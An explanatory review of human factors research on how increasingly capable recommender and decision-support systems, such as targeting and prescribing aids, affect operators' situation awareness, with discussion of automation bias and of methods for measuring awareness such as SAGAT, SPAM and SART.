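# How operators' situation assessment changes as recommender systems grow more capable

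## What does an operator still have to assess when a system recommends the decision?

A recommender, or decision-support system, proposes an assessment or a course of action to an operator, who may accept or reject it and remains responsible for the decision. In 2026 doctors use software that warns them about drug errors when they prescribe, employers use recommenders in hiring, and armed forces use them to find and rank targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe operational use by the United States, most recently in Iran, and expanding use by states in Gaza, Ukraine and elsewhere. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems that only advise.

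Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked how recommendations affect an operator's own understanding of a situation. They worry that a person who rarely has to assess the situation may be unable to do so when the system is wrong.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how a recommender might help a targeting analyst. Software agents combine intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. The analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage, then picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The system returns a revised plan with a new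 collateral estimate and a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The analyst's superiors and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

The analyst still has to find out how old the satellite image is and whether the confidence level refers to the presence of the vehicles, to their being military, or to the value of hitting them. The civilians' posts are evidence that both soldiers and civilians are nearby, so the analyst also needs to know whether the collateral estimate counts the people who wrote them. Restricting the search to forces on station may have excluded a better option ten minutes away, and the ranked list leaves out lower-ranked sites.

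Some of the figures on the screen also deserve more trust than others. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will act, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. Physics determines a blast radius, but whether the vehicles leave in the next half hour depends on an enemy commander, and more data will not remove that uncertainty. The analyst may see both predictions as numbers in the same column. With a recommender, the analyst now has to assess the software as well as the battlefield. CSET recommends that commanders ask whether the present setting resembles the one the system learned from, whether gaps in sensor coverage or enemy deception have skewed its data, and whether anyone has defined what the system is for.

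### Situation assessment and situation awareness

Situation assessment is the process by which an operator works out what is happening and what it means. Situation awareness is the knowledge that results. The most widely cited model, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides that knowledge into three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant facts, such as how many vehicles are at a site and when the image was taken. Level 2 is comprehension, which combines those facts and relates them to the operator's goals. For example, the operator may understand that the vehicles are a unit preparing to leave, so there is little time to decide. Level 3 is projection, which here means estimating where the unit will be in twenty minutes and who will be near it.

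An analyst working alone mostly goes through these levels in order, but a recommender can supply the top one, projection, directly. For example, it may report that the target will probably leave within the hour, without the analyst having seen the facts behind that projection. This may still count as awareness under Endsley's definition, which covers knowledge however a person acquired it. But if the projection is false, an analyst who never saw the supporting facts won't know which of them to doubt.

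Awareness also feeds back into assessment, because what people already believe about a situation directs where they look next and how they interpret what they find. So the operator's judgement is seldom an independent check on the recommender's. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that people anchor on a recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which invites confirmation bias. If that is right, the recommendation has already shaped the assessment that the operator is supposed to test it with.

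### How much of the task the system does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a system can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In the targeting case, the software collects the intercepts and images (acquisition), fuses them into a list with confidence levels (analysis), and pairs aircraft with munitions (choice). People may reject the pairing, and they still carry out the action.

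Within each stage, a system can have more or less authority. The usual scale for the choice of action has ten levels. At the first, the computer offers no help. At the next three, it presents all the alternatives, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at the sixth, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At the seventh, it acts and then reports to the operator. At the eighth, it reports only on request, and at the ninth, only at its own discretion. At the tenth, it acts and ignores the operator. A recommender in the strict sense falls in the lower half of this scale. The operator can reject either a shortlist or a single suggestion, but only a shortlist requires the operator to compare options.

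The degree of automation ranks systems by both the stages they cover and their authority at each. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, software that outlines possible vehicles in an image could be right as often as software that prints the name of a site to strike, but the first gives the analyst an image to interpret, while the second gives only a name.

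### Three senses of "more capable"

People who call a recommender more capable may mean that it is more automated, that it errs less often, or that it has become better at the task than the person checking it. The last two don't always occur together. A terrain warning in a cockpit may be right nearly every time about a hill that any pilot could see in daylight. A diagnostic system may be wrong in a third of very hard cases and still do better than the doctor who reviews them.

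Reliability, the share of cases in which the recommender is right, probably affects operators' awareness by changing how often they check the sources. A system that is wrong one time in five gives its operator a steady reason to open the sources and regular practice in reading them. When the error rate is one in a thousand, the operator has hardly any reason to look and may go for months without seeing a mistake or learning the conditions that produce one. Perception of the underlying facts would decline first. Some reduction in checking is still sensible, because the loss matters only in the one case in a thousand when the recommender is wrong.

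The degree of automation affects how operators think. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that experienced operators keep in mind mostly the results of earlier predictions and decisions, and few raw readings. Building this picture takes time, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who no longer makes the predictions has no such results to draw on, however good the displays are. Automation can also help, though. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots flying on autopilot reported planning less deeply when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think about other things.

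A different problem arises when the system is more skilled than the operator. The operator may read every source, think hard and understand all the facts, yet still be unable to tell whether the recommendation is good. Their awareness, in Endsley's sense, may remain largely intact, but their judgment of the recommendation loses its value as a check. Relative skill can also change while the software stays the same, as when a trainee replaces a retiring expert or an expert gets out of practice.

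A new version of a system may well change all three at once. An experiment that also changes all three together can show that awareness fell, but not which change caused it.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is one of two terms for operator failure that writers often confuse. It means monitoring a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Glancing once an hour may therefore be enough if a machine is dependable and can shut down safely and cheaply. An example of complacency comes from control rooms, where managers have traditionally required operators to log readings so that they stay attentive to a steady process. As Bainbridge remarks, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

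Mosier and colleagues define automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing," a definition given in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. A recruiter shows this bias by reading the software's score and skipping the application.

The same definition covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds in an experiment where participants prescribed drugs with correct alerts, incorrect alerts, or no decision support. Correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert it should have raised, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing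 errors than without support. Most of the errors they missed were serious, and the worst were potentially lethal. The comparison with unaided prescribing shows that participants could have caught many of these omission errors themselves. The commission errors came from false alerts, as when a prescriber abandons a suitable drug because the software warns of a danger that does not exist. Omission errors were more common by 13.5%, but the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions, so the experiment provides little evidence that either kind is the greater threat in general.

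An operator can commit either error without being complacent. For example, an operator might monitor the system diligently by opening every source behind a ranked list, but read each one in light of the ranking and still approve the wrong target. Trust is distinct from both error and complacency. It is an attitude toward the system, and it may or may not match the system's record.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Endsley's conundrum

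Bainbridge traced these troubles to the designer. A designer who considers operators unreliable tries to remove them from the process, automates whatever has a known solution, and leaves people the tasks that were too hard to automate. The main one is taking over when something has gone wrong. But manual control skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may make it oscillate after taking over, and will then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants at the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

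Reducing the operator's job to monitoring alone does not help. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

The operator still has to assess whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. A computer following fully specified rules applies them faster, and to more variables, than a person can follow in real time, so the operator can judge its decisions only at a more general level. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not adequate to the task, it is hard to see by what standard the operator should accept one decision and refuse another. Bainbridge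 called this monitoring "an impossible task." Designers could make a computer easier to check by having it decide with methods, and at a speed, that people can follow, even where these are technically less efficient. The most successful systems may also require the greatest investment in training operators, even though they seldom need a human to step in.

In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) describes an automation conundrum in which operators have less situation awareness, and are less likely to be able to take over when needed, as designers make a system more autonomous, reliable and robust. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* explains that "more automation" includes using it for more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels and over longer sequences of tasks.

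The two versions differ more than they appear to. Endsley's combines reliability with the degree of automation but leaves out relative skill, the basis of Bainbridge's impossible task. Endsley's also centres on situation awareness, while some of Bainbridge's ironies don't depend on it. A pilot may know exactly what is wrong with the aircraft but no longer have the manual skill to fix it, so a bad takeover doesn't by itself prove that awareness was lost. Neither version implies that automation makes results worse overall. A system that fails once a year and leaves its operator helpless could still do less harm than the operator would have done alone.

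Both authors were also thinking mainly of a machine that controls something and a person who must take over from it. With a recommender, taking over means rejecting the advice and making a better decision, and the operator may get no signal that this is needed. Bainbridge held that automatic systems should fail obviously, and warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. With a mistaken target list, the operator may miss the fault simply because the list looks like a correct one.

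*Ironies of artificial intelligence* supports the hypothesis with a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had great trouble understanding what the automation was doing. The count shows that the problem is real, but not that it grows with capability, because it leaves out flights on which pilots understood the automation well enough or the automation prevented a crash. Bainbridge argued largely from cases and a handful of experiments, including one by Ephrath and Young with mixed results. They found that performance was better under manual control when there was a single variable to control, but better with the autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. This finding about performance doesn't show what the pilots knew at the time.

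## How is an operator's situation awareness measured?

Researchers mostly measure what an operator understood by asking, and the timing of the question affects the answer. Operators asked after a shift remember events as more orderly than they were and forget misreadings that later events corrected. Questions asked during the shift distract operators from the work and give them hints about where to look. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews 14 earlier reviews, which together cover more than 477 studies. It counts 38 measurement tools and finds little evidence on whether most of them work.

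### Freezing the task

The tool with the most evidence behind it is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley developed in the 1980s. The operator works in a simulator. At an unpredictable moment the simulation stops, the displays go blank, and the operator answers questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Experimenters compare the answers with the simulator's records or, if a question requires interpretation, with answers from experts who have full knowledge of the situation.

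The questions should cover everything the operator needs to know. In *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, a 1994 conference volume edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, Endsley explains that people who expect questions about altitude will watch altitude, and that a new display can improve awareness of one thing while worsening awareness of another. In one of Endsley's own experiments, a three-dimensional display improved awareness of other aircraft's altitude but worsened awareness of their range and bearing, a drawback that questions about altitude alone would not have revealed.

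The published procedure is to freeze each scenario at least two or three times, ask 10 to 15 questions at each freeze, and score perception, comprehension and projection separately. The invented scores below, for two targeting analysts, show why the levels need separate scores.

| | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 8 of 12 |
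| Analyst B | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 12 |

Analyst A has read the images and intercepts but can't tell where the enemy unit will be in twenty minutes. Analyst B can predict the unit's position but knows almost nothing about the vehicles or the age of the image, and is probably repeating the recommender's projection. Their total scores are identical, but only Analyst A has the facts needed to notice that a projection is wrong. With four questions per level, one lucky guess changes the score for that level by 25 points, so experimenters need several freezes and several operators before they can conclude much.

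Critics of the method argue that the questions change the awareness they are meant to measure. A question about fuel may remind a pilot of a fuel reading or make it seem more relevant. There is also no standard set of questions, so each result depends on how well the experimenters chose theirs. The method can't be used during a real operation or battle, because neither can be frozen.

### Asking while the task continues

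SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and measures how long the operator takes to answer questions about the situation. Its developers reasoned that knowing where to find a fact can be as good as remembering it. For example, an air traffic controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if they can find it with a glance at the screen.

*Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) reports a test of SPAM, SAGAT and other measures on twelve air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. For SPAM, a telephone line rang at the controller's desk. Once the controller picked up, an experimenter read out a question and started a timer. The controller might be asked which of two aircraft was lower or whether two flights would come into conflict. Controllers took almost ten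 seconds to pick up and another four to answer.

The operator decides when to take the questions, so they tend to come in quiet moments. A slow answer may also mean that the operator was busy, and SPAM scores correlate with workload. Recommenders add another difficulty, because when the recommender's conclusion is on the screen, a quick and correct answer may show only that the operator can read it.

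### Separating knowledge from a habit of saying yes

An operator who tends to believe whatever the screen shows will do well on any test in which most statements are true. McGuinness, in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, addresses this problem by giving operators both true and false statements about the situation, asking how confident they are in each answer, and scoring the results with signal detection theory. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the theory as a framework for decisions based on noisy, imperfect evidence.

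The scoring uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements that the operator accepts as true. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false statements that the operator accepts as true. The measure of knowledge, called d-prime, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 gives a z of 0, and 0.84 gives about 1. An operator who accepts true and false statements equally often has a d-prime of zero, however often that is.

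Suppose two more analysts each judge 20 true and 20 false statements.

| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Answers right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst C | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 65% | 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 |
| Analyst D | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 70% | 0.524 + 0.524 = 1.05 |

Analyst C looks much better informed when judged on the true statements alone, but Analyst D has the higher percentage of right answers overall. Their d-prime scores are close, which means they can tell true from false about equally well, but Analyst C says yes more readily. A second formula, −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures that readiness, with negative numbers meaning a leaning towards yes. It gives −0.77 for Analyst C and zero for Analyst D. Replacing Analyst C's recommender with one that makes fewer false statements would improve the analyst's decisions without improving the analyst's knowledge.

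With so few statements, each d-prime has a margin of error of about 0.8 or 0.9, so the method is better for comparing groups than for assessing individuals.

The confidence ratings help distinguish not knowing from being wrong. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist writing in the volume that Gilson and colleagues edited, argued that far more accidents and near misses come from a faulty picture of the situation than from having no picture. On a freeze question, a wrong answer and "I don't know" usually both score zero. But an operator who is unsure may check, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to. If Analyst C were 90% confident on average and right 65% of the time, the 25-point gap would itself be a warning.

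### How well the questions work

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM on sensitivity, the share of studies in which the measure detected a difference that the researchers expected, such as one between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the recommended procedure, compared with 64% for SPAM. Endsley also compared whether the questions disturbed the work. None of 11 SAGAT studies found harm to performance or workload, but 6 of 15 SPAM studies did. SAGAT may be less disruptive because it freezes the whole task, including the aircraft, while the operator answers, whereas the aircraft keep moving during a SPAM phone call.

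These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The sensitivity score counts a measure as failing if it doesn't find the expected difference, even when no difference exists. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) raises a more serious objection to Endsley's third test, the test of whether awareness scores predict performance. A paper received full marks if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, however many were not.

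This rule makes success very likely even when the link is modest. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. With that sample size and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance, and the chance that at least one of three independent tests does is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. Endsley also averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations and got a mean of about 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the mean was 0.29. Even that may be too high, because 14 of the papers left out the figures for a total of 139 results, many described only as not significant.

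Bakdash and colleagues believe the sensitivity and intrusiveness results have similar flaws, but did not recalculate them. SAGAT may therefore still be the more sensitive measure. The finding that it is not intrusive seems less secure, because eleven small studies could easily miss a moderate effect. Endsley, who invented SAGAT, also wrote the reviews that supply nearly all the evidence for its validity, although many independent teams ran the underlying experiments. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes this concern and still recommends SAGAT as the best current practice.

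Later work has also found a modest link between situation awareness and performance. Bakdash later led a systematic review of 678 correlations from 77 papers, which found a mean correlation of 0.26 and a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. At the mean correlation, situation awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive association.

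Bakdash's review concludes that improving awareness may not improve performance by a meaningful amount, which is a fair warning to designers who treat awareness as a substitute for performance. The questions may still measure knowledge, because performance also depends on skill, tactics and luck. A good recommender would probably weaken the correlation between awareness and performance further, since an operator who simply accepts its advice can perform well while knowing very little.

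### Why self-ratings can rise while knowledge falls

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is cheap and does not interrupt anything. The best-known scale is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, from the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine. Its authors asked aircrew what distinguished good awareness from poor, and grouped the answers into the demands a situation makes on attention, the attention a person has available, and the person's understanding. Taylor and Selcon proposed combining the three ratings as

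awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator using a seven-point scale might rate understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 before the recommender arrives, which gives a score of 5 − (6 − 4), or 3. Afterwards the work is much easier, so the operator rates demand at 2. Supply stays at 4, and understanding drops slightly to 4. The new score is 4 − (2 − 4), or 6, which is double the old one even though the operator reports understanding less.

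Some evidence links awareness with workload. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose when people used unmanned vehicles for inspections. But a recommender can reduce workload by assessing the situation for the operator, and in that case lower workload doesn't indicate better understanding.

Apart from the formula, self-ratings are limited because people can't rate what they don't know they are missing. Endsley suggested in the 1994 volume that self-ratings mostly measure confidence. Consistent with this, *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and questions with checkable answers. In one study that used McGuinness's method, people with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. People also rate themselves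 higher after a success. An operator whose recommender is usually right will often succeed, and may take that as a sign of understanding.

The controllers in the study by Durso and colleagues hardly distinguished between awareness and understanding when rating themselves (the two ratings correlated at 0.88). Those who rated their understanding higher left more control actions unfinished at the end of the scenario. They may have judged themselves poorly. But controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the present also left more actions unfinished, while those who correctly answered more questions about the future left fewer. So some controllers who rated their understanding highly may have understood the present well but neglected what was coming. The study had twelve participants and used a lenient threshold for significance, so it can't establish which explanation is right.

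Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside factual questions, because an operator's confidence probably influences whether they open the sources at all. An operator who rates their awareness highly but answers the questions poorly is unlikely to check the sources.

### Eye movements and results

Eye tracking records where an operator looks, how often and for how long. It runs continuously and captures some of the process of assessment, whereas a freeze captures only the resulting knowledge. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared such recordings with direct measures. They found that awareness correlated with how often and how long people fixed their gaze on something, but not with blink rate or pupil size. However, only four of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure.

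Eye tracking is better at revealing gaps in perception than at confirming knowledge. It can show that an analyst never looked at the date on a satellite image, and so cannot have read it there, but not whether an analyst who stared at the date for two seconds took it in. It also reveals little about comprehension or projection, and changing light makes the recordings less reliable outside the laboratory.

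Inferring awareness from results is even harder, since an operator may take over clumsily because of faded skill rather than poor awareness, and a good result may be luck. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found a curved relationship between awareness and performance, and a team's success did not show that its awareness had been high. Agreement with a recommender is an even poorer guide to awareness, since a person can agree without assessing anything.

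Some experimenters remove an item from the display and time the operator's reaction. Endsley objected that an operator who doesn't react may still have noticed the change. A controller who sees an aircraft vanish from the radar may assume that it has landed or that its transmitter is off, or may decide to deal with it later.

Planted errors are more informative, because the operator has a clear duty to correct them. Durso and colleagues had people playing pilots repeat instructions back wrongly. In one scenario, a colleague who was in on the experiment also entered a false route to Kansas City, which then appeared on the radar screen. The false route resembles a recommender's mistake more closely than any of the questions do. Controllers caught 50% of the errors when working alone and 54% with the colleague, and those who did well in one scenario did not reliably do well in the other.

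None of the other awareness measures predicted who would catch errors when working alone. In the scenario with the colleague, correct SAGAT answers about the present accounted for 20% of the variation in errors caught. The experimenters scored only four errors per scenario, so the weak results may be partly due to too little data. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that an operator with high awareness scores will catch a recommender's mistakes.

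### Awareness of the recommender

Taylor and Selcon distinguished an operator's understanding of the outside environment from knowledge of how the aircraft's systems work, and added that operators need to know what they don't know. SAGAT can also include questions about the system, but in practice most questions concern the outside situation, such as the altitudes and conflicts Durso and colleagues asked about.

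For a recommender, an experimenter would also need to ask what sources the ranking uses and what it omits. The most important questions are about the recommender's error boundary, the conditions under which it tends to be wrong. An analyst could score perfectly on an ordinary SAGAT test by knowing exactly how many vehicles are at a site and where they are heading, yet have no idea that the software often mistakes buses for troop carriers when the sun is low.

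Questions about the error boundary are difficult to score because testers can locate the boundary only by testing the software under many conditions, and a very reliable system produces few errors to learn from. Questions about where vehicles are or which images the software used are easier to score, because the simulator and the software's logs record the answers.

Scoring also gets harder as the recommender becomes more skilled. Experts often supply the answers used to score questions about what a situation means. If the recommender understands the situation better than the experts do, an operator who has learned from it may be marked wrong for a correct answer. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), written for people who test military systems, predicts that measuring awareness will become both harder and more critical as automation and AI spread.

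### Whose awareness counts?

An analyst may not remember when a satellite image was taken, even though the time is on the screen. SAGAT, which blanks the screen, scores this as a gap. SPAM, which leaves the screen visible, scores it as knowledge if the analyst finds the time quickly. Some researchers, including Stanton and Salmon, would say that both tests are wrong to measure only the analyst's awareness. They hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools, and consists in how information moves between them. On this view, forgetting the time is not a gap if the time reaches whoever needs it when they need it.

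This theory of distributed awareness describes much real work well. In an operating theatre or a command post, no single person has all the information, and a team can fail because information did not pass between members, even if each knew their own part. Dekker, who supports the theory, also warns that treating awareness as something an individual has makes it easy to blame people, because investigators who already know how an accident ended can always say that the operator "lost" awareness.

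The theory has produced few usable measures. Researchers have mapped how items of knowledge connect across people and equipment, but most of this work models awareness without measuring it. Friendly-fire deaths in the 2003 Iraq war showed the need for better measures. Among the dead were two British airmen, killed when a US Patriot missile shot down their Tornado. Partly in response to such cases, Salmon reviewed the available techniques in *Situation awareness measurement* and judged that none was yet valid and reliable for command-and-control settings.

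The dispute affects what researchers can conclude from a study of recommenders. If the software stores more information and the operator remembers less, an experimenter who tests individuals will report a loss of situation awareness, while one who tests the whole system may report an improvement. Both could be right while the recommender works properly. When it is wrong, the individual view seems more useful, because a fact that exists only inside the recommender can't help anyone check it. But the person who knows the fact need not be the operator. If a colleague has read the satellite image separately and knows it is six hours old, the team can still catch a ranking based on the assumption that it is current.

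## Does awareness fall as the recommender takes over more of the task?

The best-known evidence that awareness falls comes from an experiment Endsley and Kiris published in *Human Factors* in 1995. Students worked on a car-navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules. The five settings ranged from the student making every decision to the program making them all. In between, the program could suggest a decision, carry one out if the student agreed, or carry one out unless the student vetoed it. Then the program failed, and the students had to decide alone.

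After full automation, students took longer to make these decisions than after manual control, and their situation awareness was lower. The intermediate settings impaired students less. Human factors researchers call this impairment the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and performance after the automation breaks down return-to-manual performance.

Endsley and Kiris considered whether the students had stopped watching, whether the automation had removed feedback they relied on, and whether they had taken the information in passively because they no longer had to do anything with it. Passive processing seemed the most likely cause, because under full automation the students still perceived the basic facts about as well as before but understood them less well, and no second task competed for their attention. They had also learned the task only for the experiment, so they had little manual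 skill to lose. The result is therefore clearer evidence about awareness than a clumsy takeover by an experienced pilot, whose manual skill may have declined. If passive processing is the cause, a recommender can't restore its operator's understanding just by displaying its sources, because the operator also needs a reason to work with them.

The setting changed both awareness and decision speed, so the experiment does not show that low awareness caused the slow decisions. A slower decision may also be just as good as a faster one.

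### Combining eighteen experiments

The navigation result fits the routine-failure trade-off, a more general claim that the more a system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Most researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and defended that analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Both papers appeared in *Human Factors*.

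Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The team ranked manual work at zero and ranked one system above another if the first had more authority at the same stage, covered a later stage, or both. So a program that recommends a strike ranks above one that only combines the intelligence, other things being equal.

These rules don't rank every pair of systems. One program might replace all the source material with a single verdict but recommend nothing, while another shows every source and suggests three strikes. The first has more authority over analysis, but the second extends to the later stage of recommending action. None of the 18 experiments compared systems like these, though an army choosing between two recommenders may well need to.

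The team also ranked the outcomes within each experiment, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. A statistic called Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, then shows how well the two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition scores higher, and D is the number in which it scores lower. P is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and Q is the number that differ in outcome.

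Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform equally well with the lower two but significantly better with the highest. All three pairs of conditions differ in automation, so P is 3. The outcome differs in two pairs, so Q is 2. The more automated condition scores higher in both, so C is 2 and D is 0. Tau is therefore 2/√6, or 0.816. If people had performed significantly worse with the highest degree, tau would be −0.816.

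The team averaged these correlations across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the trade-off predicts, although the workload figure was not statistically significant. In nearly every experiment that measured performance before and after a breakdown, more automation also looked better before the breakdown than after it.

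These averages show how consistently an outcome changes with automation, but not by how much. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 if awareness falls by a statistically significant amount, whether that is five points or fifty. It scores 0 if awareness falls by the same amount but there were too few participants to detect it. An average of −0.29 could therefore mean that operators lost a little awareness or most of it.

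A trade-off is not by itself a reason to automate less. Suppose that a more automated recommender raises an analyst's success rate by 5 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 30 when it fails. The gain and loss balance if it fails in one case out of seven. If it fails less often, the more automated version gives better results on average, even if the analyst knows much less about the situation. The calculation changes if the failures tend to come in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

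### When the system starts choosing

The meta-analysis found the steepest decline where a system goes from analysing information to choosing an action. Six of the 18 experiments covered that transition. In those six, the average correlation with return-to-manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall, while the correlation with routine performance was +0.68, compared with +0.51 overall. The team called the transition a critical boundary and advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over matters.

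Their explanation draws on the generation effect, which the psychologists Slamecka and Graf described in 1978. People remember words better when they come up with them than when they only read them. A person who chooses an action may likewise remember the facts the choice depended on. In the targeting case, an analyst who pairs aircraft with munitions has to look up each blast radius, whereas one who approves the recommender's pairing can skip that step.

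The figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments. Nine of the 18 experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and two of those crossed the boundary. Reichenbach led one (2011, tau = −1) and Manzey led the other (2012, tau = −0.816), for a mean tau of −0.91. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary may well be real, but two such closely related experiments can't show that it holds across different kinds of work.

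Crossing the boundary makes no visible difference to awareness. Three of the six experiments measured awareness, with correlations of −0.71, 0 and 0. Their mean, −0.24, is slightly weaker than the average for all 11 experiments that measured it. If operators stay aware by choosing for themselves, awareness should fall most clearly where the system begins to choose, but these few data don't show that.

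Other work does suggest some benefit from leaving the choice to people. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots did a monitoring task alongside a simulated attack. They responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and they controlled the weapon release than when the computer did everything. This suggests that they were more alert, though not necessarily that they understood more.

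In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that AI decision aids meant only to support a person's decision process often automate it. The person then risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. On this argument, the formal right to decide is not enough to keep an operator involved, because an analyst who receives a finished recommendation may have done none of the choosing.

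### How firm is the fall in awareness?

Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, it fell as automation increased in five, showed no significant trend in four, and rose in two. Endsley was a co-author on four of the 11. Awareness fell in two of these, the navigation experiment and one published in 2000. It rose in the other two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) and, more weakly, an experiment published in 2004.

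The average correlation only just reached significance. Its published p-value was 0.049 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall in awareness. Recalculating from the 11 correlations gives 0.050, and a two-sided test, which can also detect a rise, gives 0.10. The two-sided test seems fairer because awareness rose in two of the experiments.

The average also depends heavily on one experiment with a tau of −1, which was unpublished at the time and shared two authors with the meta-analysis. Without it, the average shrinks to −0.22, and even the one-sided p-value rises to 0.10. The meta-analysis team urged caution about the link between awareness and the trade-off because they had so little data.

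The 11 experiments did not all measure the same thing, either. The meta-analysis combined direct questions, such as those in SAGAT, with self-ratings and with omission and commission errors. The team counted errors because an operator who follows wrong advice has not realised that it is wrong. But the operator may have known every relevant fact about the situation and still trusted the system's interpretation of them. Counting such errors as lost awareness also makes it harder to show that lost awareness causes errors. Self-ratings can distort the results in a different way, since a SART score can rise merely because the work has become easier.

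A study of air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman shows how much the findings depend on the definition of awareness. The meta-analysis counts it among the 11 studies and gives it an awareness correlation of zero, but according to Endsley the study did not measure awareness.

The profession's public position is more confident than these data justify. In *The AI Danger In the Making*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society cites decades of research showing that automation and AI leave people with poor situation awareness. Much of the older research compared automated work with manual work, so it can't show whether awareness keeps falling as a system takes over more of the task.

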